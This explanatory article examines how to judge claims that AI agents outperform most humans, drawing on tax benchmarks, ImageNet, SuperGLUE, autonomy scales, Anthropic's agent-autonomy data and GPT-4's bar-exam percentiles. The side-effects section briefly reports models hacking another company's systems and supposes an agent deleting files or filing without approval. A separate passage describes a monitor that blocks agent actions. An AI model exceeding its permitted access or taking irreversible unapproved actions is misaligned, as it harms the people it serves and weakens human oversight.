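# How to determine whether AI agents have surpassed most humans at a task

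## What a claim to have surpassed most humans must specify

A claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has surpassed most humans at a task compares the system's performance with that of some group of people. Researchers, companies and journalists have made such claims about chess, quiz shows, photographs, reading tests and, lately, office work. The first finding in the technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, is that AI is "surpassing human-level performance". The evidence about human performance tends to be the weaker part of the comparison. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which are measurements of how people perform on the same tasks as the system. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well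 enough documented to support claims of "super-human" AI.

The claim "This agent prepares tax returns better than most people" leaves six things open: which system did the work, what the task was, which people it beat, what conditions both sides worked under, how the results were scored, and how far ahead the system finished. Income tax is a convenient example because a return has a right answer and researchers have tested recent systems on it in some detail.

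### Six blanks in a sentence about taxes

The term "agent" is ambiguous. A model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing each action itself. An agent that prepares tax returns might ask for a missing wage statement, look up a rule, fill in the form and check it. The software around the model, called a harness or sometimes a scaffold, provides its tools, memory and instructions.

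Changing the harness can greatly change the result. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 the taxpayer's data and the official instructions and had it work out the return. It got 38% of returns entirely right, and 66% once it could search the web. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 40% right without web search, slightly ahead of GPT-6, and 48% with it, well behind GPT-6. So even a claim about which model is better at taxes must specify the harness. Gogani Khiabani, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, similarly found that when older models wrote tax software, an agentic set-up brought a smaller model close to larger ones working from plain prompts, and sometimes past them.

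The claim must also specify the task. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) divides tax filing into collecting the documents, entering their contents into software, and calculating the return, but it tests only the calculation. The first version of this benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them) contained 51 invented and fairly simple federal returns, with every input already in order. Many people would probably say that the first two jobs are the annoying ones, and that software does the calculation anyway. DAPLab's *TaxBench*, a Columbia University benchmark still in development, is meant to test whether an agent notices what information is missing and asks for it. A system could calculate returns perfectly and still be bad at noticing and requesting missing information.

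A claim that an AI agent is better than "most people" must specify a reference population, the group that the human baseline is meant to represent. For preparing tax returns, that group could be all adults, adults who file their own returns, or accountants. A result's percentile is the share of that population that scores below it, so "better than most" literally means above the 50th percentile. The same tax return could place a system near the top among all adults but near the bottom among accountants. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that AI researchers often use whichever people are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers, and report the results as "human level".

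The tax studies by Bock and colleagues and by Han and colleagues report no human scores, not even from a convenience sample. Bock and colleagues set their baseline at 100% because they compare models with conventional tax software. An ordinary taxpayer working by hand from the official instructions might well score below 38% on the same returns, so a score of 38% does not show that a model is worse than most people.

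That taxpayer's score would also depend on the conditions, which include time, tools, pay and practice. For the AI system, the main worry is contamination, which is exposure to the test questions or answers before the test. Bock and colleagues put their data online in 2025, so the training data of later models may include it. Han and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write a tax program in a single pass, and the program got 92% of returns right for tax year 2024 but only 52.5% for tax year 2025. Contamination could explain the gap, because the 2024 returns had been public for a year. But open-source programs that implement the 2024 rules had also been public for a year, and the 2025 rules may be harder.

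The scoring rule can change the result as much as the harness does. Bock and colleagues count a return as correct only if every line they check matches exactly, because the tax authority accepts nothing less. They also report a lenient score that allows errors of up to $5 a line. In 2025 their best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32% of returns right under the strict rule and 52% under the lenient one. It got 81% of individual lines right. Much of the difference arose because models often calculated tax from the percentage brackets instead of using the printed lookup table that the instructions require for incomes under $100,000. In one return, this gave a tax of $2,789 instead of the table's $2,792, so the whole return failed under the strict rule.

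Someone also has to verify the answer key. DAPLab had a certified accountant review all 55 reference returns in one of its tax datasets. Han and colleagues sampled 50 boxes from the tax forms and compared a model's code for each with a reference program. They found seven disagreements, and in one the reference program was wrong. It gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

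Finally, the claim must specify how much better the agent is. "Better" could mean one more correct tax return out of fifty, or half as many errors. A lead of one return could disappear on a different set of fifty.

### From champions to paid annotators

For a long time, games made most of these details easy to specify, because their rules fixed the task, the conditions and the scoring. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Nobody had to define the reference population either, because a system that beats the champion would presumably beat everyone the champion beats.

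Exam-style tests consist of hundreds or thousands of short questions with one accepted answer each. Most have no human champion to compare a system with, so researchers paid some people to answer a sample of the questions and called the result human performance. Systems then caught up quickly. Romero and colleagues report that by late 2024 leading models had reached about 90% on MMLU, a test of many academic subjects, and 85 to 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70%.

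Researchers have since turned to work that takes many steps. Stanford HAI now gives agents their own part of its technical chapter, with benchmarks such as OSWorld and WebArena, in which a system operates a computer or uses websites. Other researchers measure a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Tasks with many steps are closer to what people mean by doing a job, but a human baseline for an afternoon's work costs far more than one for a multiple-choice question.

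### One man's errors, or woman's, on ImageNet

The best-known human baseline in AI comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. A program's "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a team at Microsoft Research reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, against 5.1% for humans. To the team's knowledge, this was the first published case of a program surpassing humans on this challenge.

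The 5.1% error rate is one person's score. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) found in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that untrained people had great trouble with the task, mostly because they did not know that the right category was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two annotators who studied the categories first. One practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, got 6.8% wrong on the first annotator's test images and 5.8% wrong on the second's. So some months before the announcement, a program already had about half the error rate of one annotator, though a higher error rate than the other.

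Programs had quite possibly passed most humans earlier than anyone claimed, because a random adult would presumably have done worse than either annotator, though the study has no figure for random adults. More than 120 of the categories are dog breeds, and 37% of the better annotator's errors came from confusing closely related things, such as similar animals. Another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed, so the study measured recall of a particular list of names as well as eyesight.

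The system's side of the comparison is no tidier. The Microsoft team reached 4.94% by combining six models. Their best single model had an error of 5.71% on the contest's validation images, which would have lost to the better annotator's 5.1%. And the winning margin was 0.16 percentage points, or between two and three pictures in 1,500. The standard error of the human figure, from the choice of pictures alone, is

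$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051 \times 0.949}{1500}} \approx 0.0057,$$

or 0.57 points, more than three times the margin. With another 1,500 pictures the same person could easily have come out ahead.

Later work suggests that the labels are also less accurate than first thought. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of their sample was mislabeled. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation images and judged that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that a third of the images needed more than one label. The human test used different images, and the five-guess rule reduces some of the problems with images that contain several objects. Still, even a small fraction of that 12% error rate would be much larger than a gap of 0.16 points.

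The Microsoft team wrote that its result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. The result showed only that its system had beaten one trained person by a tiny margin on one dataset.

### "Superhuman" reading

SuperGLUE, a benchmark from 2019, combines ten tests of English comprehension and gives a human score for each. By 2023, the best systems outscored humans on six of the ten, and humans ranked eighth overall. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where the human scores came from ("NLU" is natural-language understanding).

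On seven of the ten tests, people answered only some of the items the systems answered. The share was smallest on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where people answered 100 of 3,245, about 3%. Their pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for one test nobody recorded it. People got 18.2% of the two-way choices wrong on that test, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay contributed.

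Some answers in the key were plainly wrong. One BoolQ passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader would answer no and lose the point. A system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may not, because it can learn the quirks of the people who wrote the key. Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study of SuperGLUE's predecessor that kept only the questions on which five annotators agreed. On average, humans gained more than three points relative to the systems, and on some tests the systems scored lower than they had on the full set.

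Other test questions may have no right answer. One SuperGLUE test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Declerck and colleagues put six of its items to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen. One item asked whether "line" means the same thing in a sentence about a dead phone line and in the phrase "a dedicated line". Eleven people gave the official answer, yes, and 14 said no.

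Some flaws put the machines at a disadvantage. For seven of the ten tests, the human score is a majority vote among five workers. If each worker gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. A system scoring 90% would then beat each of the five workers but still fall short of "human performance". A majority-vote score is not a percentile of any population, so it is a poor guide to whether a system is better or worse than most people. Declerck and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the evidence showed neither that the systems were superhuman nor that humans were still better.

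### Two true reports about GPT-6

A newspaper could quote Han and colleagues correctly and report either that GPT-6 gets 62% of tax returns wrong or that it gets none wrong.

In the first case, GPT-6 works out each return directly, without web search. In the second, it writes a program from the tax forms and their instructions, with one small function for each box. The harness runs the program on solved returns from OpenTaxSolver, an open-source tax package, and has the model rewrite the functions for any boxes that come out wrong. This repeats until every box matches. The researchers then freeze the program and run it once on new returns, and it gets all of them right.

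In the second set-up, GPT-6 has better conditions as well as a better harness, because it can check its work against solved returns. The checking seems to explain little of the difference, since a program that GPT-6 wrote in one pass without it already got 95% right. (Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably scored about 50 returns without a program and 40 with one, so the two figures may not cover quite the same cases.) A third newspaper could keep the weaker set-up, change only the scoring, and report that GPT-6 fills in 83% of boxes correctly.

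Results on professional work disagree in much the same way, and again the headlines can all be accurate. For taxes, none of the three reports provides evidence on whether GPT-6 is better than most people. Experts wrote the returns and checked the answers, but neither team reports having anyone take the test.

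## Whether AI systems now act or only answer

In the tax tests, the models worked out returns from complete data. None of them wrote to an employer about a missing wage statement or filed anything with the tax authority, both of which a human tax preparer might have to do.

Whether AI systems now do jobs like filing a tax return depends on whether one means that they can do them, that they are allowed to, or that people use them that way. A model might be able to prepare and file a return while the company selling it blocks filing for legal reasons. If another company allows filing, most of its customers might still only ask about deductions. People often treat evidence about one of these questions as evidence about another. Chat logs show what users ask for, which is weak evidence of what a system could do, and a benchmark score doesn't show that anyone trusts the system with real work.

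A claim that AI agents have surpassed most humans at a task is mainly about ability. But the evidence available depends on what agents are allowed to do and how people use them. If nobody lets agents work alone, records of real work can show only how well people and agents perform together.

### Who is whose consultant

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank for remotely operating undersea equipment. The car industry has a similar scale for self-driving.

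In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a scheme that grades AI performance by human percentiles and grades autonomy separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that autonomy in this scheme describes how people and the system interact, and that a system does not need it for a high performance grade. A system could therefore outperform nearly everyone and still act only when asked.

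*Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3, two middle levels. A consultant plays a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it. A collaborator works with the person as an equal, and the two coordinate goals and tasks. An observer could tell them apart by watching who starts each piece of work and who can change the plan. A chatbot that explains a tax deduction on request is a consultant, while a system that proposes a different way of filing and then divides the work with the taxpayer is closer to a collaborator.

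Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. Their five levels take their names from what is left for the user to do. For a tax return, they might look like this:

| Level | The user's role | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The taxpayer plans the work and fills in the form, and asks the agent for a rule or a sum |
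| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work, and the taxpayer can edit the agent's entries or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and fills in the return, and asks for preferences and feedback along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the taxpayer only when it is stuck or before a risky step, such as filing |
| 5 | Observer | The agent prepares and files the return, and the taxpayer can only watch |

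The two scales use the same words for different things. The "consultant" is the AI in one and the user in the other, so a system "at the consultant level" could either wait for questions or run the whole job and occasionally ask for advice.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can do little but has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, so working unsupervised is not evidence of ability.

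Their definition gives the developer most of the control over an agent's level of autonomy, which seems too simple. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval, so two people may use the same product at different levels. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that the model, the user and the product shape together. This view fits the facts better. It also implies that a level of autonomy, like a tax score, belongs to a whole set-up rather than to a model.

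### Forty-five seconds, usually

The same study has some of the best public data on how long agents run before a person steps in. Anthropic measured the length of "turns" in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat.

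Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, partly by comparing how long its agent runs with an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs. If the agent can do five hours of human work in forty minutes, a forty-minute run already uses all of that ability.

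The other reason is stronger. The longest turns grew steadily across model releases, whereas a gain in ability alone should have produced a jump with each new model. Something else was probably changing too, such as users' trust or the tasks they chose. It is hard to say exactly what, because the users were also changing. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, which Anthropic suggests as one reason the longest turns got shorter.

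Approval settings show more directly how much users permit an agent to do. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. The experienced users may also have been giving it harder work. A rising interruption rate therefore doesn't show that an agent is getting worse.

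Claude Code is mostly for programming, so for a wider view Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) from the interface through which other companies build on its models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. The figure can also err in the other direction, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

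People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. So agents seem to get the most freedom on the work where comparing them with professionals would be most interesting.

### Short leashes at work

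In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the people who build agents. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and kept only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use.

Most of these deployed agents (68%) ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It does each task on its own but cannot choose a different one. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only inside a closed test environment.

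The limits seem to reflect what teams permit at least as much as what agents can do. Research prototypes in the full survey ran for substantially more steps, and the interviewed teams said they limited steps on purpose because problems get complicated, the agent's plans vary from run to run, and long runs take time. But a deliberate limit can also reflect ability. A team that doesn't trust its agent past ten steps may have seen it fail on longer runs, and developers named reliability as their main difficulty.

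The survey provides less evidence on whether the agents outperform people. Among the teams that answered the question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the output. Only 39% compared their agent with a baseline that was not an agent, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. The baseline could be older software or human work, so at most 39% of these teams compared their agent with people, and perhaps far fewer did. The comparison can be difficult even for teams that want to make it. For example, one personnel agent replaced a mixture of human procedures and software, and nobody had a separate score for the human part.

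Some interviewed practitioners said that their agents outperformed people tenfold, but they were talking about speed. An agent that drafts an insurance request in minutes is useful when the clinic is short of staff, even if a clinician would have written a better one. Of those who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but Pan and colleagues had selected for agents that reached deployment, so teams that tried an agent and went back to people would mostly be missing.

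The sample leans towards the researchers' professional networks and, in the interviews, towards the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also about a year old, which is a long time in this field. The interviewed teams that named their models were using ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3.

### What "leads" means at Anthropic

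In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. On this index, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale by Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can complete most of a task end to end from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an AL5 system as one that would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without a person. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

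"Leads" therefore has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary English. A person still picks the task, writes the prompt and supervises, which would be around level 3 or 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Since more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, roughly two-thirds of it was at AL3, where people direct the agent closely.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

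Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The ratings could be wrong in either direction. Claude may give itself too much credit, but its known mistake in the February study was to see human involvement where there was none, which would make agents look less autonomous than they were. It would help to have a sample of the same tasks rated by both the staff who did them and outsiders.

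If the raters and definitions stayed the same, modest rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The rise is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff now hand over bigger pieces of work to AI. But the index measures how people and AI divide the work, so a task can reach AL4 even if a good engineer would have done it better. It might also reach AL4 because the agent is cheap and always available.

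Some outside evidence comes from METR, which published an assessment in November after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and interviews with staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This conclusion is compatible with the index, because people still supervise and set direction at AL4.

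Readers cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, complains more generally that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

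### Fifty steps and a helpful supervisor

Once a system acts, a test of it has to measure things that a test of answers can ignore. The simplest is the accumulation of errors. Suppose that a job takes $n$ steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that any uncorrected error spoils the result. Then the chance of a correct result is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n.$$

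An agent with $p = 0.95$ completes 77% of five-step jobs, 60% of ten-step jobs and 8% of fifty-step jobs. An agent with $p = 0.99$ completes about 61% of fifty-step jobs, nearly eight times as many. On a test of single answers, the two would score 95% and 99%, which many readers would call about equal.

Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, and an agent with $p = 0.95$ that repairs half of them would finish ten steps correctly 78% of the time instead of 60%. But one misread instruction at the start can spoil everything after it. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess anonymized conversations and programming requests from November 2025, including how much autonomy users gave it and whether it succeeded. As expected, the success rate was lower for tasks that would take a person longer. People's errors accumulate too, so this alone is no reason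 to think that people are better at long tasks, but it does mean that an agent's lead on short questions may not carry over to long tasks.

Human help can make an unreliable agent look reliable. Suppose a person checks the work of the agent with $p = 0.95$ after every five steps of its fifty-step job. If the person catches and fixes every error, the job always comes out right. On average, the person would find errors at about two of the ten checks. Anyone who saw only the finished work would see a perfect record, though the agent alone would succeed 8% of the time.

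According to Anthropic's February study, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the joint results got better while people did less, the agent probably improved, although the tasks may also have changed, and Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. Because people still intervened 3.3 times per session on average, these figures don't show how often the agent would have succeeded alone.

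Some interventions also matter more than others when judging an agent's skill. A correction may be what made the result right, but supplying a missing password doesn't reflect on the agent's ability. When Anthropic sorted the reasons why people interrupted Claude Code, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 5%, users had changed their minds about what they wanted, which also happens with human contractors. When the agent paused on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%.

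A test could handle this by running the agent once without help and once with help, and recording what each intervention contributed. Feng and colleagues suggest similar evaluations, in which a user works alongside the agent so that researchers can measure autonomy separately from ability. A score with help can still be worth having because it shows whether people do better with an agent than without one, which is often the more useful question for an employer.

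An agent's actions can also have side effects, whereas a wrong answer to a quiz question changes nothing. An agent could prepare a flawless tax return but delete the folder of receipts, or file the return before the taxpayer has looked at it. A scorer who checks only the return would give full marks. Someone has to inspect the agent's log and the state of the computer afterwards to catch these side effects, then decide how many marks to deduct for a deleted folder.

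In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The risk is small for any single action, but at that average rate a job of a hundred actions would include almost one that nobody can undo. Many companies avoid this problem by restricting the agent. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues lets its agent read the company's live systems and write bug reports for engineers, but not change anything. That is sensible, but a clean record under such restrictions doesn't show how the agent would behave with a human engineer's access. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in 2026 OpenAI found its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. This shows that agents can act independently on real systems, but not that they do so better than people.

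### Mostly software, so far

AI systems have moved further from answering to acting in software than in any other field. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which ran to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. It also reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

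AI research at Anthropic is further along still, if the index is reliable. By Raj's account, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Anthropic is not a typical company, since its staff build the tool, know its weaknesses and probably have fewer doubts about using it than a hospital would.

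In finance and corporate services, agents are common but tightly limited. Pan and colleagues found that 44% of the deployed systems they surveyed served finance and banking and 42% served corporate services, compared with 48% for technology (a system could count in several fields). Anthropic's figure is only a few percent, but Anthropic counted actions rather than systems, so a coding agent that edits files all afternoon counts for far more than a bank's agent that makes four lookups and stops.

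Academic social scientists use AI more to answer than to act. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March. It found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research, mainly for writing code and editing prose, but only 20% had adopted agents that write and run the analysis themselves. The respondents had access to both kinds of tool and often had suitable work for an agent, so the gap probably reflects habit, trust and know-how more than what the systems can do.

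The order of the fields may depend a lot on how easy the work is to check. A programmer can run the code and see whether the tests pass, although The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In law, medicine or finance, checking work can take nearly as much expertise as doing it. For the insurance agent in the study by Pan and colleagues, the first sign of a mistake may be a financial loss or a patient still waiting for approval.

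## Which people the system is compared with

The claim that an agent does a job better than most humans is neither true nor false until someone specifies which humans, even if the agent does the whole job alone. For example, fewer than one adult in a thousand speaks Finnish, so a student a few months into a beginner's course can translate a Finnish news story into English better than most humans, and so could the clumsy translation software of twenty years ago. Among people who speak both languages, the student and the software would both rank near the bottom.

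Comparing an AI agent with all adults is informative for tasks that nearly everyone does, such as recognizing a face or understanding a spoken request. For tasks people have to learn, outperforming most adults mainly reflects how few of them have learned the task. Romero and colleagues compare AI with an even wider group, the whole world population. They acknowledge that this group includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it may be an easier standard for AI to meet than healthy, educated people.

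Some researchers limit the comparison group by education. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the "well-educated adult" as its standard, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Outperforming this group would be good evidence of ability in skills that schools teach, such as working out percentages or following written instructions, but almost no evidence of ability in Finnish, which most educated adults have never learned.

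People who have practised the task are harder to beat. If the system beats them, that shows its lead doesn't come from their unfamiliarity with the task, but researchers then have to state how much practice they had. On ImageNet, the program GoogLeNet beat an annotator who had practised on 100 pictures but lost to one who had practised on 500.

Employers and clients usually care most about how a system compares with working professionals. If a system beats most translators on the texts that clients send, a client who picks a translator at random would more often than not have done better with the system. "Professional" still needs to be defined carefully, because a translator of medical leaflets may rarely translate news stories.

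A system that beats the best human result on record has beaten everyone with a recorded result, but losing to that record is almost no evidence of how the system compares with most people. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-learning methods designed by agents for six tasks with the best published human methods. The agents matched or beat the human record in 10 of 72 set-ups, eight of which were on one task, labeling emotions in text. On another task, classifying items in a network, the best agent got 77.1% right, just short of the record of 78.0%. That record came from a list of 81 human entries, so the agent may well have beaten most of the researchers on the list.

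The best human score also depends on how many people have taken the test. If $n$ people drawn at random take it, the best of them outscores, on average, a share $n/(n+1)$ of the population. That is about the 91st percentile for ten people and the 99.9th for a thousand. Saying that a system beat the best human tested is therefore a much weaker claim if ten people were tested than if a thousand were.

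### The skilled adults in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) specifies its reference population in advance. Its lowest level of AI performance, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems perform at or above the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Better than most" roughly matches the Competent level if "most" means most people with the skill.

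The choice addresses an objection that Morris and colleagues raise to an older definition of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They point out that this definition doesn't specify which people. In their own scheme, a system whose task is writing English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Otherwise it could pass the 50th percentile just by writing passable English, because most of the world's adults can't. The rule also applies to the Finnish student.

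Comparing a system with skilled adults leaves open how skilled those adults must be. For writing, the comparison group could be the hundreds of millions of people who are literate and fluent, or the far smaller group of professional writers, whose median skill is probably much higher.

Morris and colleagues don't always follow this rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Their definition of Expert requires it to match the 90th percentile of people who can draw. They call their ratings approximate, and perhaps DALL-E 2 would have passed anyway, but the example shows how easily a comparison with skilled adults can become a comparison with everybody.

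### Four percentiles for one bar exam

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, the test that American law graduates take to become lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the reported score with those of different groups of people.

The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written work. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the ones it reported. The most likely source is a chart from Illinois for the February 2019 exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

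February is a flattering month, because most people who take the exam then are repeating it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. Two years later, 35% of the repeaters passed, compared with 62% of the first-timers. Martínez's estimates for GPT-4 fall as the group gets stronger:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
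|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The Illinois figures come from published charts, but Martínez had to estimate the other two rows. He assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal curve. Its mean is 287.6, twice the official multiple-choice mean of 143.8, because the examiners scale the written part to match. For the spread, he used New York's pass mark and pass rate in the formula

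$$\sigma = \frac{x-\mu}{z},$$

where $x$ is the pass mark, $\mu$ is the mean, and $z$ is the point on a standard normal curve that has the share of failing candidates below it.

On this curve, GPT-4's 298 beats 62% of first-timers, while a score of 270, the most common pass mark, beats 31%. Removing everyone below 270 leaves 69% of the candidates, and GPT-4 beats 31 of those 69 points:

$$\frac{0.62-0.31}{1-0.31} \approx 0.45.$$

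(The paper's abstract says 48th percentile, which is the figure for a score of 300.)

The 15th percentile for writing is less reliable. To get it, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written part, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed thanks to a strong multiple-choice score, and including them would probably raise GPT-4's rank. But the rank could also be too high, because he questions GPT-4's score of 140 on the grounds that the graders of its essays departed from the official procedure in several ways.

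According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first calculated GPT-4's percentile reject Martínez's conclusion. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes a talk in which Martínez said that first-time test takers are the fairest comparison group in general, but that people who passed are the right group if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. That seems right, since the choice of group should depend on what the reader wants to know.

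The prompt mattered as much as the choice of comparison group. When Martínez reran the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 70.9% of answers right with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with tailored instructions and worked examples. Among candidates who passed, that difference moves GPT-4 from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on this part.

All four groups consist of people who prepared for a bar exam. An ordinary adult would almost certainly fail one, so even by the lowest estimate GPT-4 was better than most humans at the exam, though knowing this would not have helped anyone choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer.

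### From the sample at hand to the whole world

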